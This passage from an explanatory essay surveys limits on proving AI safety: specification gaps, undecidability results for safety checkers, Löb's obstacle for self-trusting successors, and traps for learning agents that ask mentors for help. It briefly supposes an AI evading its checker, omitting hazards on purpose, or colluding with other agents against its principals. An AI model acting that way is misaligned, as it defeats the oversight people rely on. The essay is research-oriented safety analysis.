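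Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when arguing that guarantees are necessary. The complaint has some basis, since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a survey of AI catastrophes, including automated warfare and AI systems that seek power. Omohundro has since denied claiming that formal methods can guarantee any safety property someone might want. In the discussion with Dickson, he described the aim as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. He included social institutions that resist manipulation alongside secure software and hardware, but modeling such institutions would raise the difficulty with psychology again.

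On this evidence, Ammann's reply to Dickson succeeds for physical systems whose connections to the rest of the world people can count and limit. For an AI that works mainly by communicating with people, the reply so far amounts to restricting what the AI may say.

### Harms without names

A specification can also be too loose or too tight. One participant in the discussion with Omohundro noted that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. Suppose we also want it never to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. A series of ordinary requests might trigger the bug, and we can't forbid that series without knowing what the bug is. If we forbid all requests, the program is useless. This problem arises even between computers, which are far more predictable than living things.

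Ammann points out that a safety specification can mark out conditions to avoid in a given setting, such as an empty battery, without describing everything people value. It can also deliberately draw the boundary cautiously. AI systems can search for surprising situations that a draft specification would allow, so that people can correct it. This seems good enough for the grid, but for broad concepts such as harm, a cautious boundary soon rules out most of what the AI is for, and a list of specific harms covers only those harms.

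Over a long enough future, even a complete list could go out of date, because its words may stop fitting the world. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the collection of things and states in its model, and its goals refer to them. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, its goals may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis.

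The island could have one without any change in the AI's goals. The AI's specification requires that the energy in the battery never fall below zero. Suppose in twenty years the islanders have scrapped the battery and rely on electric cars, which feed power back to the grid while parked. "The energy in the battery" could now mean the charge in every car on the island. The AI might then satisfy the specification during a blackout, because the cars are charged but their owners have driven them to the beach. The phrase could also mean the charge in only the cars that are plugged in, but owners can unplug them at any moment, and the old model didn't allow stored energy to disappear suddenly. The original specification doesn't settle which reading is right.

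The same thing has happened to more important concepts. Doctors used to treat a stopped heart as death, but surgeons now routinely stop a patient's heart, repair it and restart it. A safety rule from 1900 against stopping anyone's heart would prohibit these operations.

De Blanc suggested a way to translate an agent's goals automatically from an old model to a new one. The agent looks for the correspondence between old and new states that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible, then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to. This seems reasonable when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one. But the search finds a closest match even when a concept has no good counterpart, so a person would have to judge whether the translation keeps what mattered. The problem is worse for an agent that keeps learning new models as it works.

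### Cheap proofs and costly models

Dickson's fourth challenge was that AI would not help in time. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but thought modelling and specification were harder. Experts had already spent millions of hours on models of physics and biology, so adding many more minds of human ability might not be enough. If the work required an AI far beyond human ability, that AI would arrive together with the dangers it was supposed to prevent. Ammann expected gradual improvement, with AI assistants drafting parts of a model, suggesting corrections and finding counterexamples. People would check the result, because an untrustworthy AI that wrote the whole model could leave something out on purpose.

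Mike Dodds' *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025) begins by distinguishing difficult things from merely expensive ones. Many proofs about software turned out to be merely expensive, and they became cheap once AI could supply the labour, as it did for Signal and the open-source libraries. The optimists were right on this part of the question. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and AI systems have gone well past that.

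There has been no comparable breakthrough in modelling the world, and most current projects concern computer systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* anticipates quantitative guarantees for control systems that combine software with physical machinery, but it describes the programme's foundational work as "long-horizon technical bets". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded through ARIA's cybersecurity call. Keystone's researchers are verifying the software that runs language models for many customers at once, where a fault might expose one customer's data to another. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a verified limit on how much data an AI agent can upload to outside networks.

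Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study with a similar focus, on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Even if we were confident that they could, we would learn little about whether anyone can model an AI's effects on a society.

One reason to expect modelling to lag behind proof search is that world models have no equivalent of a proof checker. An AI searching for a proof can make a million attempts and let the checker reject the bad ones within seconds. Observations can show that a world model is wrong, but they often come slowly, and no number of them can show that the model allows for everything that might happen. So Dickson's prediction has held up for modelling, though two years is a short time and AI might still speed up the experiments that models depend on.

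AI can already help find forgotten cases, and we can estimate how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two AI systems separately list hazards for the island grid. Each finds 40, and 32 are on both lists. The second system found 80% of the first system's hazards, so if it found about 80% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 48, so about two are missing from both. The estimate assumes that a hazard one system misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Systems trained on similar text probably miss many of the same hazards, which would make the true number missing higher.

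## Do theorems of logic rule such proofs out?

Some critics think that theorems Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing published in the 1930s rule out proofs of AI safety, even if the world model and the specification are perfect and no cases have been forgotten. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, argues from these theorems that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

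The theorems limit what a checker can do if it has to work for every program, and several papers from 2026 work out these limits for AI agents. But a proof of safety only has to work for one program.

### Programs that never stop

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

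Turing proved that no program can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose there were one, called *H*, that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *D* loops for ever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it will run for ever. Either way *H* is wrong about *D*, so *H* can't exist.

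*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's theorem still allows an algorithm to give correct answers for a great many programs, although any algorithm applied to the whole problem will fail on infinitely many inputs.

No checker can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, because we could use such a checker to solve the halting problem. Suppose that the only harmful thing a program can do is open a vault. Take any program *M* and build a second program *S*, which runs *M* in a sealed simulation and opens the vault if *M* stops. *S* is safe exactly when *M* never stops, so we could find out whether *M* stops by checking whether *S* is safe.

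Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program a few lines long that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, and computers have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸. Certifying this program as safe would therefore mean proving the conjecture. In a million steps of testing, the program did not open the safe. A similar program, which opens the safe if it finds a square number of at least a million, did so at step 1,001.

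Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result from opening safes to nearly everything a program might do. It says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a certain property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length, so a checker can reject every program that contains the command for opening the safe. Every program that passes is safe, but the checker also rejects programs that contain the command and never run it.

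### A violation leaves a record

If a program opens the safe, anyone can confirm it by running the program on the same input for the same number of steps. But no finite record of a program's behaviour can confirm that it never opens the safe, because that claim covers every input and every future step.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, express this difference in the language of logic. A Σ₁ statement, such as "some input makes this program do harm", claims that at least one case passes a finite check, so one example is enough to establish it. A Π₁ statement, such as "this program never does harm", claims that every case passes such a check, so it needs a proof.

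A more capable AI doesn't remove the difference. Kang and Kim consider a system in which an AI proposes attacks on a program, a checker tests them, and a computable rule determines when the search stops. They prove that such a system will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI's proposals are. A better AI finds more attacks before the search stops, but its failure to find one never proves that the program is safe.

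A proof can succeed where such records fail because it doesn't check cases one by one. The invariant for the spending gate covered endless payments in a few lines. Kang and Kim note that the search for an invariant is a search for a finite object, so anyone can check the result if the search succeeds. The theorems only rule out a guarantee that the search will succeed. An unsafe program has no valid proof of safety, and any given proof system also lacks one for some safe programs.

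### What a gatekeeper can promise

Suppose an AI submits programs to a gatekeeper, which has to decide whether to run each one. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can admit every safe program and no unsafe one if each admission needs a certificate that a machine can check. With such a rulebook, we could find out whether any program *M* stops. We would write a program *S* that is unsafe if *M* stops and safe otherwise, then run *M* while searching for a certificate that *S* is safe. Either *M* would stop or the certificate would turn up, so we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

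The proof can even produce a safe program that a given rulebook leaves out. If the rulebook never admits an unsafe program, we can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and open the safe, which would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but the rulebook can't admit it. When Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, each was fewer than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

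Some requirements are harder still. If a program must eventually answer every customer, we can't always confirm a violation either, since a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

A time limit makes the question decidable. To learn whether a program opens the safe within its first million steps, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for a million steps, though the result doesn't cover an open-ended future. No method that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case. For any shortcut, a programmer can write a program that applies the shortcut to its own code and then does the opposite of what the shortcut predicts. A shortcut that finishes well before the limit is wrong about this program. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much, because for some programs a checker that is always right would need about as many steps as the machine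 has possible states.

Programs that defeat a checker are rare unless somebody writes them for that purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and left out those whose behaviour remained unresolved. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest ones, a test of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs, but a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is more reassuring about ordinary software than about a capable AI, which may know how its checker works and have a reason to get past it.

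Fortunately, a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify everything. Let *O* be the set of programs it must admit and *P* the larger set that it may admit, because they are safe. It needs a checkable set *A* that contains all of *O* and nothing outside *P*:

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

No such set exists if *O* includes every safe program, but one often does if *O* includes only some of them. The Linux kernel already works this way. Its checker for small extension programs admits those it can prove safe and refuses the rest, including some harmless ones. A gatekeeper that requires a proof with every program does the same.

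The drawback is that the gatekeeper refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many are refused under the rule that forbids the harmful command anywhere in the code, using every possible machine of a very small kind. The rule admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47% of those with five. Better rules would admit more, but whether the drawback is acceptable depends on whether the gatekeeper admits the useful programs.

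### When the program rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. Suppose a fixed rule turns each version of a program into the next and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change whether it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be certified permanently only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

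The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In a simple counterexample, a program is safe if it always replies. Each update adds 1 to every reply, except that it makes a program hang if the program's reply to the first question is 0. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, because it makes a program that always replies 0 unsafe. But a program that starts by replying 1 to every question goes on to reply 2, then 3, then 4. Its behaviour changes with every update, and a one-line induction proves that it will never hang. The theorem rules out a general method for predicting the effects of updates, but not a proof about one sequence of updates that somebody designed to be predictable.

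Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help. A supervisor that could fully judge a general AI would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a serious objection to plans in which the supervisor has to understand everything the system might do. The spending gate doesn't have to, since it only compares two numbers before each payment. Kang and Kim explain that a monitor of this kind replaces a claim about the program with the claim that every route to the outside world passes through the monitor. The second claim may be false, but it is usually much easier to investigate.

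Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a gate that decides which updates a self-improving AI may adopt. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their counterexample is an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that makes random choices also can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update.

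If the gate only has to compare scores on a test of limited length, with a limited number of proposed updates, it can run the test on every update. Moser and colleagues prove that this finds an update with a higher test score whenever there is one among those proposed. But they also construct a chain of updates in which each one raises the test score, and so meets the gate's standard, while lowering the true score. This could happen if each new version learned one more of the 100 tasks on the test but forgot two of the thousands that aren't on it.

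*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that makes some mistakes. The chances of accepting a harmful change must have a finite sum, since otherwise there is no hope of surviving forever. The chances of accepting a good change must have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. The paper shows when a gate can meet both conditions and when none can. The second condition makes the problem hard, because a gate that accepts nothing easily meets the first.

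### Choosing programs that come with proofs

The standard reply to all these results is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose starting with components proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, each with a proof that it has the property. They also suggest a filter that checks each of an AI's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

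Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that AI systems will stop, because a filter can't check an output that never arrives. A language model does a limited amount of work for each word, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly, using tools and writing its own plans, may run forever. They would add a step counter or a growing penalty for running time.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only moves the problem. Each finite machine may be checkable, but a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can certify every safety property that holds across all finite machines. This objection has the same weakness as the argument about updates, because engineers only need proofs for the machines they build.

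Still, even if every run of a system is forced to end, there may be far too many possible inputs to check. And if people restart the system every morning, the series of runs has no end, so a claim about the whole series still needs an invariant that carries over from one run to the next. A system with a suitable invariant, such as the spending gate or the island grid, doesn't need to stop at all.

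The reply works well for programs designed with a proof in mind. The developers of seL4 and CompCert could change their own code when something about it was hard to prove, so they didn't need a method that could verify every kernel or compiler.

Developers of a neural network, by contrast, choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and an optimiser then adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Nothing in this process favours networks with short proofs of safety. The result might be safe for reasons that nobody can turn into a proof, or unsafe in a way that no test has revealed. The theorems don't rule out a safety proof for that particular network, but the advice to choose a program with a proof is of little help after training has produced the network.

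Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building guarantees into an architecture before training begins. For example, a network's last step can force its output to lie between 0 and 1, whatever the training does. Kang and Kim similarly advise building any system that contains an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment. In practice, this may mean proving something about the gate around the network rather than the network itself. The alternative is to search for a proof after training. For a single pass through a network, the obstacle is the amount of computation the search takes. Undecidability isn't an obstacle there, because the pass is a fixed, finite calculation.

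### What a system can prove about itself

A self-improving AI might choose its successors itself, accepting only those it can prove safe. It would then have to reason about its own reliability, and a different set of theorems applies to that reasoning.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an AI, *A*, that examines programs and may report that a program always stops. They call *A* safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. Their argument uses a program that runs *A* on the program's own code, loops forever if *A* reports that it stops, and otherwise stops. If *A* is safe, it can't report that this program stops, because the program would then loop and the report would be false. The program therefore stops. People who trust *A* can prove this, but *A* can't report it. Panigrahy and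 Sharan conclude that a safe and trusted AI can't match people on every problem that people can provably solve.

The people in this argument assume that *A* never makes false claims, a premise *A* itself can't use. A second AI given that premise could reach the same conclusion, and people would have similar trouble with a puzzle about their own reliability. So the result shows little about people and machines in general. A reasoner can't take its own soundness for granted, but an AI that plans to hand over to a successor with the same methods seems to need that assumption.

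Löb's theorem, published in 1955, makes the difficulty precise. Let *T* be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for a standard system of arithmetic, and the general form is the same:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

The arrow means "if … then". By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove, even though the claim looks harmless.

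The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to *T* as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that *T* doesn't prove φ. If *T* doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts *T*, so *T* proves φ.

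### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. An agent tiles if it creates a similar or better version of itself, which then does the same. In the paper's setting, all the agents share the same axioms, and an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

Suppose the first agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove in *T* that building it is safe.

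1. The successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves "*b* is safe".
2. To approve the successor, the agent must therefore prove that for every *b*, if *T* proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this about a given *b* only if *T* already proves "*b* is safe".
4. *T* would therefore have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones. If *T* can also prove that some action is unsafe, it is inconsistent.

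So an agent with a consistent proof system can't approve even an exact copy of itself by this route. It could approve a successor if it could foresee every action and prove it safe, but that rules out smarter successors. Leaving its own code unchanged wouldn't help either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the modification is sound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that, for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is another part of the environment.

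The problem extends beyond agents that prove theorems about arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent when the agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Löb's theorem can also help programs trust each other. Levine describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, each program will find it and cooperate, so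 □φ → φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, φ is provable too, so they cooperate. Each FairBot needs only one specific fact about the other, whereas the agent with a successor needed a guarantee about everything the successor might ever prove. Levine warns that the same mutual transparency could help AI agents collude against the people they work for.

### Stronger logics and fixed checkers

Each agent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger proof system than its successor. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the extra axiom "*T*₀ is consistent", *T*₂ be *T*₁ with the axiom "*T*₁ is consistent", and so on.

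The extra axiom is enough because, if *T* is consistent, every claim it proves of the form "this never does harm" is true. Kang and Kim explain that if such a claim were false, there would be a finite violation, which *T* could confirm by calculation. *T* would then contradict itself. An agent that uses *T*₁ can therefore trust the safety proofs of a successor that uses *T*₀, and an agent that uses *T*₂ can approve one that uses *T*₁.

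But the logic gets weaker with each generation. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ can approve a chain of a million successors, but the last one, which uses *T*₀, can't approve another like itself. This is a minor inconvenience for any number of rewrites fixed in advance, because a higher starting point requires only a few more axioms, but no starting point is high enough for an endless chain. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions for endless chains, in which each agent can justify activating the next and the logic never falls below a chosen strength. So Löb's theorem doesn't rule out endless chains, but they need something less direct than a successor with the same simple rule.

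A more practical way around the obstacle is to put the proof checker where no agent can rewrite it. Every action by every successor would need a proof that this checker accepts. The agents then don't have to prove anything about each other's reliability. The people who install the checker have to assume only once that its logic is consistent, and they already make that assumption whenever they rely on a formal proof.

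This also requires a separate proof for each action, and the system must forgo any action without one. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself after proving that the change is useful, and notes that the program must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. If the checker can never be changed, its errors can't be corrected. Kang and Kim list several errors in Lean's checker that its developers corrected in 2026, at least one of which made it possible to "prove" a falsehood. If people can replace a faulty checker, the safety claim depends on what they install in future, which a proof about today's version doesn't cover.

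### Belief instead of proof

People expect to reason well tomorrow because they have good evidence that they will, not because they have proved it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a mathematical theory of such expectations that assigns probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

Levine explains logical induction as a stock market. Each day the logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement of arithmetic, while a slow process works through the proofs. A statement's price is its probability. By definition, no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If the inductor kept pricing some recognisable kind of true statement too low, a trader could keep buying them and profit without limit. The inductor therefore has to learn the pattern, often long before the proofs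 arrive.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is at least about 90%. It also comes to assign a low probability to a never-ending search finishing within any stated time, even if nobody can prove that the search never ends. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inductor never becomes certain that its own logic is sound. Its probability that ordinary arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit, unless it has been given that as an axiom.

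This removes the logical obstacle but gives weaker assurance. The theorems describe what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long it takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run. At any given time, the probability the inductor assigns to a particular statement may be badly wrong. Good calibration isn't enough for an endless chain, because an agent's doubts about its successors would still have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Panigrahy and Sharan also find that replacing strict correctness with calibrated probabilities doesn't remove the limitation they proved.

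More recent work looks at how such errors pass from one version of an agent to the next. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, extends a 2025 result about when an agent has no reason to modify itself. That result assumes the agent has no error in its beliefs about what its future self will choose. The note allows an error of up to ε and finds that no self-modification then looks better by more than ε, so the error doesn't grow over a single step. The note adds that the error will be a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, and the derivation doesn't establish that it will.

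*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) studies agents whose abilities keep growing and whose checks on new components are imperfect. For certain designs, it proves that the agent's average shortfall against a standard of comparison shrinks towards zero, and the proof has been checked in Lean. The guarantee depends on stated assumptions about how reliably the agent generates, tests and runs its new components. It also covers only average performance, and the average shortfall can approach zero even if an early mistake was catastrophic.

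## Can a learning agent be proved safe in a world it does not yet know?

A world model that people write in advance can't include what nobody has thought of. An agent that learns can revise its model when something new turns up, which suits an open-ended future better. But it has to learn from the world it acts in, where some mistakes can't be undone.

### Two doors

A trap is a situation in which an agent permanently loses much of what it could otherwise have achieved. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors every day. One earns it 1 point each time, and the other leads to a cell where it stays for ever and earns nothing. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example of this form to show that no algorithm can guarantee good behaviour both in the world where the left door is safe and in the world where the right door is.

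The agent can find out which door is which only by opening one. If it tries the left door first with probability *q*, its chance of ending up in the cell is *q* when the trap is on the left and 1 − *q* when the trap is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. An agent that opens neither door avoids the cell but earns nothing. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the agent has no information about which door leads to the cell.

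Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that no mistake is permanent. Some results assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Others assume that the world restarts after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this second kind of guarantee, if they cover a wide enough range of worlds, eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a simulation but not in surgery. Designers can sometimes make these assumptions true by keeping actions reversible, but many useful actions can't be reversed.

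### Why curiosity kills the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its policy at a given step is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

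An agent is asymptotically optimal, in the stronger of two senses, if its value approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1, in every world that a computer could simulate. This demand seems weak, because even an agent stuck in a cell meets it when nothing better is available there.

The theorem also assumes that, in the true world, no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards for ever. Under this assumption, called No Heaven, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some date the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being so restricted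 that it can no longer destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything.

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to try some course of action, but stops after 50 attempts.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the 51st attempt and then pays perfect rewards for ever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this world out.
3. In the second world, the agent passes up perfect rewards again and again, so its value stays well short of the best available. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in every world, which contradicts the starting assumption.
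4. So the agent never stops trying. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls to zero.

An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump from a great height to find out whether the jump would turn into flight. One of the three researchers remembers wondering about this as a child and being bothered that the question could never be settled.

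The theorem applies to agents that meet a particular standard of performance, so an agent that accepts a lower standard may avoid its conclusion. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable worlds, sometimes stops exploring because it expects to lose more reward than it would gain. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of ½, and another has given nothing so far but might some day start giving 1. After the second action fails at step 100, the agent estimates only a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give a reward, and stops trying it. But the same agent does explore on its first step, so whether it meets a trap depends on its initial beliefs.

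Incapacity can also be harmless if people arrange it in advance. From the start, the spending gate kept the recorded total within the limit, so a shopping agent could try every possible request without exceeding it. The theorem is most worrying for traps that nobody has blocked.

### An agent that assumes the worst

The two doors are no longer a problem if the agent can ask somebody who knows which one to take. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent with a mentor, who may be a person or a system already known to be safe.

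The agent gives each of its possible world models a probability, which it updates with Bayes' theorem. If it is 95% pessimistic, it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It judges each plan by the worst result that any selected model predicts, and picks the plan whose worst result is best.

Such an agent would rarely explore, so at each step it may let the mentor act instead. To decide, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. It tends to hand over when its plausible world models disagree so much that each of its own plans would do badly in at least one of them.

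Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent does more than imitate. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent learns to prefer the first.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let *E* be any event that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. If β is the degree of pessimism, the chance that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

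(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model. To see what *c* is, imagine a "doomsday twin" of the true model, which makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The initial probability of this twin is *c* × *w*.

Until *E* happens, the two models predict the same observations, so the twin stays *c* times as probable as the true model. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, by the same kind of argument that limited the danger score earlier. So if β is close enough to 1, the twin probably stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

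With *w* = 1%, *c* = 1/10 and β = 99.999%, the limit is 0.00001/0.001, or 1%. The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, with no end date, and nobody has to define *E* or even think of it. This looks like one of the strongest answers I know of to the forgotten case, but it has greater drawbacks than the example suggests.

The value of *c* depends on the event. Under a prior that halves the probability of a model for every extra bit in its description, an event that takes 30 bits to describe has a *c* of about one in a billion, and β has to be closer to 1 by the same factor. Nobody can calculate *c* for an event they haven't thought of. The agent also avoids good new events, such as a cure for a disease, as well as bad ones. And if the world changes so much that any action would cause something that has never happened before, the agent's worst-case value falls to zero and it asks the mentor,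 who may be just as unfamiliar with the new world.

### A limit on regret

Kosoy's agent also asks for help, but its guarantee is a regret bound. Regret is the total reward of the best policy, chosen by someone who knows the world, minus the agent's own total. An agent in the cell adds 1 point of regret every day for ever. A useful bound grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero.

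The agent starts with a finite list of *N* hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and always has at least some minimum probability of taking one of the best long-term actions. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. It takes each planned action only if the advisor might do the same under every hypothesis on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor decide. It also deletes hypotheses whose probability falls below a cut-off.

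In the two-door example, the agent needs to ask the advisor only once. It sees the advisor open the left door, which a sane advisor would never do if the trap were behind it, so the agent rules out that possibility.

In the proof, the agent delegates only while its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so it learns at least a certain amount, on average, each time it delegates. Because its list of hypotheses is finite, its initial uncertainty is limited, and so is the number of times it needs to delegate.

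Kosoy's limit on total regret grows as the ¾ power of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the ¼ power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on total regret becomes 1,000 times larger, so the limit on average regret per step falls to a tenth. The number of delegations grows only tenfold.

This doesn't rule out traps completely, since the agent may delete the true hypothesis. The proof limits the chance of that, averaged over the hypotheses, to *N* − 1 times the cut-off. With ten hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.1%, the chance is at most 0.9% over the whole endless run. But the regret bound gets worse faster than *N* grows, and designers must choose the horizon in advance.

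Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks a mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns this into a simple rule: follow an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. A situation is familiar if it is within a threshold distance of one where the agent has already seen the same action. For a run of *T* steps with situations described by *n* numbers, the threshold is *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 1). With a million steps and two numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.01, and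 about 10,000 situations can all be unfamiliar to one another. With ten numbers, the threshold is 0.28 and the count rises to about a million, so the agent might have to ask for help at nearly every step.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to a guardrail that checks another AI's actions. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If the committee always adopts its members' highest prediction of harm, it never underestimates the danger, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member who is right. Since some theories are far-fetched, the guardrail consults only the plausible ones.

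It ranks the theories by their probability given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose an AI is considering a new way to charge the island's battery, and three theories give different risks of fire.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the total down to this rank | Chance of fire |
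|---|---|---|---|
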